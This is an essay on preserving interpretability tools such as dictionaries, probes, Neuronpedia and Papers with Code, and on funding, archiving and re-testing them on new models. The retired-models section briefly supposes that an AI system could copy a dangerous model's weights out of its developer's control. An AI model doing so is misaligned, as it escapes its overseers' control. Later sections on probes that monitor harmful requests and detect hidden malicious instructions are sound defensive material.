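Papers with Code joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, with a promise that it would stay neutral and free to use. It later partnered with arXiv, the preprint server that hosts most machine-learning papers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed the site in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by Codesota, which aims to replace it. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face.

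López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, write that the closure destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including old result tables and links to independent implementations. They conclude that a company's sponsorship isn't enough to make research infrastructure permanent, and want journals and conference proceedings to keep records of verified code instead. Their general point is sound, and the broken promise of 2019 supports it.

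Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a dataset of links between papers and code with about 300,000 rows, as well as a set of evaluation tables, so their statement that the links from third parties were not preserved looks too bleak. The archive may be missing recent entries or some of the third-party links, but a large part of the collection survives because people had copies they could put online again. The archive can't replace the steady work of adding new papers, checking the results and correcting mistakes.

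Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, has started to rebuild that part. In the forum thread *Reviving Papers with Code*, posting as nielz_r, he explains that AI agents read the papers and assemble the tables, and he checks the results himself. When he posted, he had covered only papers he already knew to be important. With AI, such a revival takes much less work than it would have in 2018, but the checking again depends on one person. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's own results system is also narrower than the old one, because it requires models to be on its site and to work with its evaluation tools.

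A feature browser such as Neuronpedia gathers dictionaries from many teams, along with labels that the teams may not have stored anywhere else. If Neuronpedia closed, the teams could upload their weights to another site, but most would need considerable computing time to recreate the labels, scores and example passages. Neuronpedia's public exports are the best protection against this loss, provided that someone keeps a copy elsewhere.

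### What the surviving releases have in common

The releases that outsiders could still use years later all described models with public weights and had files that other people could copy. But openness wasn't enough to keep Lucid's tutorials working on Colab, even though Lucid had public code, a permissive licence and thousands of stars. GPT-2's neuron explanations reached a second host because Lin wanted to build something with them, knew how to repair the code and could ask one of the original researchers for advice. Neuronpedia survived early 2024 because Lin could afford to work without funding for a while.

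These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often tools last. People remember Microscope and Papers with Code because OpenAI and Meta backed them and many researchers used them. Popular tools are more likely to be rescued because they attract forks and volunteers, and their failures draw more complaints. An obscure tool may leave no public record, whether it is a probe whose only copy disappeared with a student's university account or a dictionary that loads without trouble for the three people who need it. Estimating a survival rate would require a list of releases drawn up before anyone knew which would last.

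## What funders and laboratories could do

Released tools fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one failure may not fix another. A grant kept Neuronpedia online in 2024, but more funding would not have let outsiders run OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. Most possible remedies have been tried before, though usually in general scientific software rather than interpretability.

### Grants for upkeep

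*Five years of supporting open source software* (Strasser and Hertweck, 2024) reports that most open scientific software lacks money for maintenance, especially once it is no longer tied to the original research. It describes a programme that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), a philanthropic organisation, began in 2019 to fund maintenance. Each project received $100,000 to $400,000 over two years. CZI's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* lists 193 grants worth $51.8 million, an average of about $268,000. Neuronpedia asked for nearly that much to run for one year.

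In CZI's survey, 95% of respondents called the funding very or extremely important to their project's success, and 85% said the same about support for the main maintainers. This is weak evidence that the funding helped, because respondents were answering their own funder and the survey had no comparison with unfunded projects. CZI also chose tools that were already widely used, which would probably have outlasted most others anyway. The review is more informative about what to fund, since maintainers of mature projects typically felt able to handle the technical work but wanted help with project management and building a contributor community.

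Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, buys maintenance under contract. It has paid €39 million to more than 110 projects, in contracts that start at €50,000 and last six to 24 months (Domenech Burin, *Building a Method*, 2026). The fund's first evaluation, *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023), covered nine projects that each received about €200,000 for six months, and relied on voluntary interviews with six of them. Most had used the money to speed up urgent work. None could charge their usual commercial rate, and some accepted 30% less.

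#### A comparison with unfunded projects

Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, tried to estimate what the German money caused. The study compares 12 repositories from four funded projects with 62 unfunded ones that had similar numbers of users and dependent packages. Its method, generalised synthetic control, has three steps:

1. Find the trends that the unfunded repositories share.
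2. Measure how closely each funded repository followed those trends before its contract.
3. Project the trends forward to estimate what the funded repository would have done without the money, and compare this with what it did.

The average effect on commits was an increase of 144%. A repository with that effect would have 220 commits in a quarter when the projection was 90, a ratio of 2.44. Each p-value in the table is the chance of an estimate at least as far from zero as its estimate if funding had no effect.

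| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged code changes | +176% | 0.04 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed code changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

Domenech Burin concludes that the money increased activity among existing contributors but didn't attract new ones or clear the backlog. The conclusion about the backlog is uncertain because the study estimated a large increase in closed issues, which it couldn't distinguish from chance with only 12 funded repositories. It also estimated a large fall in releases, but its method fitted releases poorly even before the funding began.

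An increase in commits is unsurprising when a contract pays people to write code. For interpretability tools, whether the work continues after the contract matters more, but these averages combine quarters during and after the contract. A better comparison group would be projects that the agency shortlisted but couldn't afford. Domenech Burin, who works at the agency, couldn't use them because of a lack of consent to use their data in research.

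The effect of small donations may fade. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), a study of GitHub's sponsorship scheme, found a short-term rise in developers' activity but no lasting growth, and even a slight decline. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) warns that payment can also change people's reasons for contributing and the balance between paid and voluntary work.

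A funder can reasonably expect a grant to pay for a defined piece of work, such as adapting a library to the next version of transformers, but has much less reason to expect one grant to make the library self-sustaining. The Sovereign Tech Fund similarly thought its own pilot could only start to lay the foundation for long-term stability.

### Paid research engineers

Funders could also pay a research engineer's salary instead of funding a project. The engineer, employed by a university or non-profit, could maintain several libraries and stay when the students who wrote them leave. CZI's *How open source software is transforming biomedicine* identifies this turnover as a particular threat to academic software.

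Some funded projects have spent their money this way. One in the German pilot paid junior developers to start maintaining the software while senior people continued as volunteers. Another set up an emergency rota covering every time zone. Strasser and Hertweck report that NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, hired a community manager and that its maintainers found the difference "really striking". These are the recipients' own accounts, but they describe specific changes in who did the work.

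An engineer would be especially useful for interpretability libraries that depend on one another. One person could test the whole chain from transformers up to MURANO before each update and warn all the maintainers. A hypothetical $200,000-a-year post covering eight libraries would cost $25,000 per library. The work would still depend on one person unless the engineer also trained others and shared access to the accounts.

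### Shared computing

A dictionary for a very large open model is of little use to a research group that can't run the model. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so holding them requires at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs such models for researchers. A researcher writes an experiment with nnsight, which turns it into a list of activations to read or change. As *NNsight and NDIF* explains, NDIF then reads or changes those activations on an already loaded copy of the model, so users don't have to host it.

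NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-J 6B, which dates from 2021. NDIF also offers to load other models and checkpoints on request. A researcher could therefore run an old model and its successor side by side, which is the comparison needed to check an old probe or dictionary.

Hosting models on NDIF gives researchers continued access to them and their activations, but only if the weights are public. Old scripts still have to be rewritten for nnsight, and experiments come to depend on one service and its future grants. Publishing the exact checkpoint with each result would let others repeat the work elsewhere if NDIF closed.

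### Permanent archives

An archive protects against lost files and closed websites. CZI, for example, deposited its review and the underlying data on Zenodo, a research archive run by the European particle-physics laboratory CERN. For each file, the Zenodo page shows a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. A later copy that gives the same code is almost certainly unchanged.

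Most interpretability artifacts are cheap to store. A dictionary with 16,384 entries for Gemma 2 2B has two tables of 16,384 × 2,304 numbers, which take about 300 megabytes at four bytes per number. A suite of 400 such dictionaries would take about 120 gigabytes, and a linear probe for the same model takes about nine kilobytes. Neuronpedia's stored activations and explanations are much larger, so a funder might pay for a second copy of those.

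The surviving archive of Papers with Code shows that copies can save much of a collection after its website closes, but archiving code doesn't keep it running. A useful deposit would include the tool's weights, its code, the labelled data, a list of software versions, and a few test inputs with their expected outputs. It should also include the weights of the model the tool was built for, where the licence permits.

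### Dictionaries from the model's developer

Researchers have no dictionaries for a new open model until someone trains them. The developer is well placed to do this because it already has the model and the computing power, and it knows the training data. Google did it for Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2, and Alibaba did it for some of its Qwen models with Qwen Scope.

Neither company covers every new model. Neuronpedia's catalogue lists Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3, but the dictionaries it lists for Gemma 4 come from David Chanin. Chanin also made a set for Qwen 3.5, and Adam Karvonen made one for Qwen 3. Outsiders can fill these gaps for small models, but the largest models require far more compute. Several teams may also train similar dictionaries without knowing of one another's work.

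Training dictionaries for a successor model is expensive for the developer, as it was for the original Gemma Scope. The developer could reduce the cost by covering a few layers at first and adding more if people use the first ones. If the successor started from the old model's weights, the developer could also continue training the old dictionaries.

Early release leads to some reuse, including Chopra's study of fine-tuning. But early releases can contain errors, such as the wrong model name in Gemma Scope 2's documentation. Developers could catch such errors by running the examples they plan to publish on a fresh machine before release. Releasing tools for a closed model would help outsiders only if the company also gave them access to the model's activations.

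### Keeping retired models

After a company retires a closed model, its own researchers can keep studying it only if someone has kept the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One of the four reasons it gives is that retiring models limits research on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

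The commitment is narrower than interpretability researchers might want. It doesn't mention probes, dictionaries, or checkpoints from partway through training. As worded, it covers Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already retired, but not the dictionaries Anthropic trained on that model. It also doesn't promise anyone access to the weights, since Anthropic says only that it will be able to make past models available again.

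Claude Opus 3 retired in January 2026 but remains available to paying users of Anthropic's website, and to others on request through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number. Users of Opus 3 receive only its text output, so they still can't run a probe on it.

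Storing a model's weights costs much less than keeping the model available around the clock. A company could store every retired model and load one for a few days when approved researchers have experiments to run. The researchers could submit code and receive results without getting a copy of the weights, much as they do with NDIF.

There is also a safety objection. *On model weight preservation* describes a hypothetical model so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down at once. Keeping its weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. This risk is a good reason to allow exceptions to the promise. The objection is weaker for a model that the company has served to the public for years without serious harm, and for small open models whose weights many people already have.

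### Labels, versions and successors

Laboratories and other makers could also take several easy steps when they release an artifact. For a probe, the most valuable is keeping the labelled texts, because anyone who has them can refit the probe with little work. If the texts contain private conversations, the maker could write similar texts that can be shared and check that a probe trained on them works on the private ones.

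A probe can sometimes be recovered after its labels are lost, but the substitutes are worse. Alpman and Altun converted probes from several model families to a new model and averaged them. On three tasks where a single converted probe left room for improvement, averaging closed 38% to 46% of the gap to a probe trained on the new model. This method requires working probes from several old models, which few teams will have.

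Recording exact versions guards against mismatches that produce plausible but wrong numbers. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that a record of any tool used to test an AI system include its repository, commit or release, maintenance status and supported software versions. A dictionary's record would also need the model's commit hash, the layer and position, the treatment of special tokens, and any scaling. The maker can write this down in minutes just after finishing the work, while someone else may need days to reconstruct it, if they can at all.

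Naming a successor maintainer helps when the original one leaves. The successor needs permission to change the code, publish new packages and manage the hosting. If nobody will take over, the maker can mark the tool as unmaintained and name the last versions that worked. Domenech Burin reports that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, used part of its German funding for an inventory to help inactive projects retire in an orderly way. Interpretability has no obvious equivalent, though a library such as SAELens could add a maintenance status to its existing list of dictionaries.

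### A short test for each new model

A team that wants to use an old artifact on a new model can find out whether it still works in five steps:

1. Run the old artifact unchanged. Before that, confirm that it still gives the expected results on the old model, so that a software fault doesn't look like a change in the model.
2. Compare it with a freshly trained version and a simple baseline, using the same test data for all three.
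3. Reset any alarm threshold on harmless text of the kind the system will actually receive.
4. For a dictionary, re-check a sample of labels.
5. Publish the results, including failures, with the exact versions of everything involved.

Suppose a company has a probe for harmful requests and 800 labelled prompts, half for training and half for testing. All the numbers here are invented, and the percentages of requests assume that scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. On the old model, the probe had an AUC of 0.91, and at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless requests, it caught 60% of harmful ones. The company then tests it on the new model alongside a newly trained probe and a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt.

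| On the new model (invented numbers) | Old probe | Fresh probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Harmful requests caught at 5% false alarms | 45% | 63% | 29% |

The old probe has an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the fresh probe and 0.78 for the text classifier, which needs no access to activations. The old probe keeps 86% of the fresh probe's advantage over guessing (0.36/0.42), but only 57% of its advantage over the text classifier (0.08/0.14). It also misses 55% of harmful requests, compared with 37% for the fresh probe.

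Keeping the old threshold could hide this. If every score had shifted upwards so that the old threshold now flagged 18% of harmless requests, the old probe would catch 73% of harmful requests, up from 60% on the old model. A team that looked only at this figure would think the probe had improved. But on 100,000 harmless requests a day, false alarms would have risen from 5,000 to 18,000.

To reset the threshold, the company could score 200 harmless prompts from its own traffic and choose the value at which ten of them trigger the alarm. It should then check the false alarm rate on another 200, where the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Alpman and Altun found that prompts from an unrelated dataset don't work for this.

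The simple baseline is worth including because it sometimes outperforms the probes. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden malicious instructions, Alpman and Altun's converted probes had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76, a probe trained on the new model had 0.77, and a classifier based on word frequencies had 0.84. But on 100 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, the word-frequency classifier wrongly flagged 22% and the converted probes flagged none. A team should therefore choose test data that resembles its own use.

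Testing a dictionary takes more work, because training a fresh one for comparison can take more compute than the test justifies. It takes less compute to continue training the old dictionary for a few million tokens, as Kissane and colleagues did, and measure how much its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) falls. A dictionary with random directions can serve as the baseline.

To check the labels, the team could draw 100 features at random and score each label on fresh passages from both models. Suppose 92 labels pass on the old model and 74 on the new one. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that would imply about 1,300 bad labels on the old model and 4,300 on the new one. The new model's pass rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A team that relies on 20 particular features should check all 20, since the random sample would probably include none of them.

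The company in this example has the labelled prompts, so it would switch to the fresh probe. Publishing the comparison would still help others who have the old probe but not the labels. Such comparisons across several models would also show which kinds of artifact are likely to keep working.

### The case for doing little

Upkeep makes sense only if it costs less than letting people rebuild what they need:

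yearly cost of upkeep < number of teams that need the artifact that year × cost of rebuilding it once

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that upkeep takes an engineer two weeks a year and rebuilding takes three. If there is a one in four chance that a single team will want the artifact, the expected rebuilding time is 0.75 weeks, so upkeep takes more time than it saves. If ten teams want it and each has to rebuild it, they spend 30 weeks in total. Most released dictionaries seem to be closer to the first case, judging by the few download counts available. Most probes are too, because they take little work to refit.

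Coding agents strengthen this argument by making old code easier to repair. In Bai and colleagues' study, an agent could run and assess a researcher's repository in about an hour. If an agent can port a script when somebody needs it, there is little point in paying a person to update it every few months for users who may never appear. An agent can fix a missing import or rename a function without knowing much about the research.

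Silent faults are harder for an agent to catch because the code still runs to the end. The agent can recognise them if the maker left test inputs and expected outputs. Otherwise, it may deliver a script that runs but gives wrong results. It also can't recover deleted weights, or lost labels that took experts weeks to write. Cheaper porting therefore gives funders and laboratories a reason to spend less on continual code upkeep and take more care over what they archive.

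Interpretability methods may also be replaced before the tools built on them decay, so a funder who had promised in 2024 to maintain every dictionary for ten years might now regret it. Sharkey and colleagues write that the methods need both conceptual and practical improvement, and that current ways of splitting networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Neuronpedia's catalogue already includes AxBench, a Stanford benchmark on which, according to its title, simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering models. Several of the site's newest featured releases, such as Jacobian Lens and Natural Language Autoencoders, use other methods.

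A claim that a new method improves on an earlier tool is hard to judge if nobody can run the earlier tool. An archived copy that works with its original software is usually enough for the comparison, without adapting the tool to each new model.

The hardest objection to answer is that every grant for upkeep could have paid for new research. The evaluations of the CZI and German programmes don't compare the two uses, so they can't show that upkeep is better. Good upkeep could also slow the field down by making old models more convenient to study than current ones. A funder who thinks today's methods are far from adequate could reasonably spend nearly everything on developing better ones.

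That argument is strongest for single-paper scripts, probes whose labelled data survives, and dictionaries for small open models that few people study. Their makers can deposit the files with test outputs and do no further upkeep. The argument is much weaker for shared libraries such as nnsight and TransformerLens, because an unrepaired fault can mislead many teams, and each would have to find it separately. It is also weaker for browsers that hold labels from many makers, which are hard to rebuild, though losing one matters less if a complete public copy exists.

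It fits least for things that nobody can recreate, such as the only copy of a closed model's weights or a set of expert labels. Someone has to decide to preserve these before the developer retires the model or the researcher leaves. A probe that monitors a live product is also an exception. It may be easy to replace, but the company still has to test it whenever the model changes, because the old probe may keep producing normal-looking scores after it stops working.
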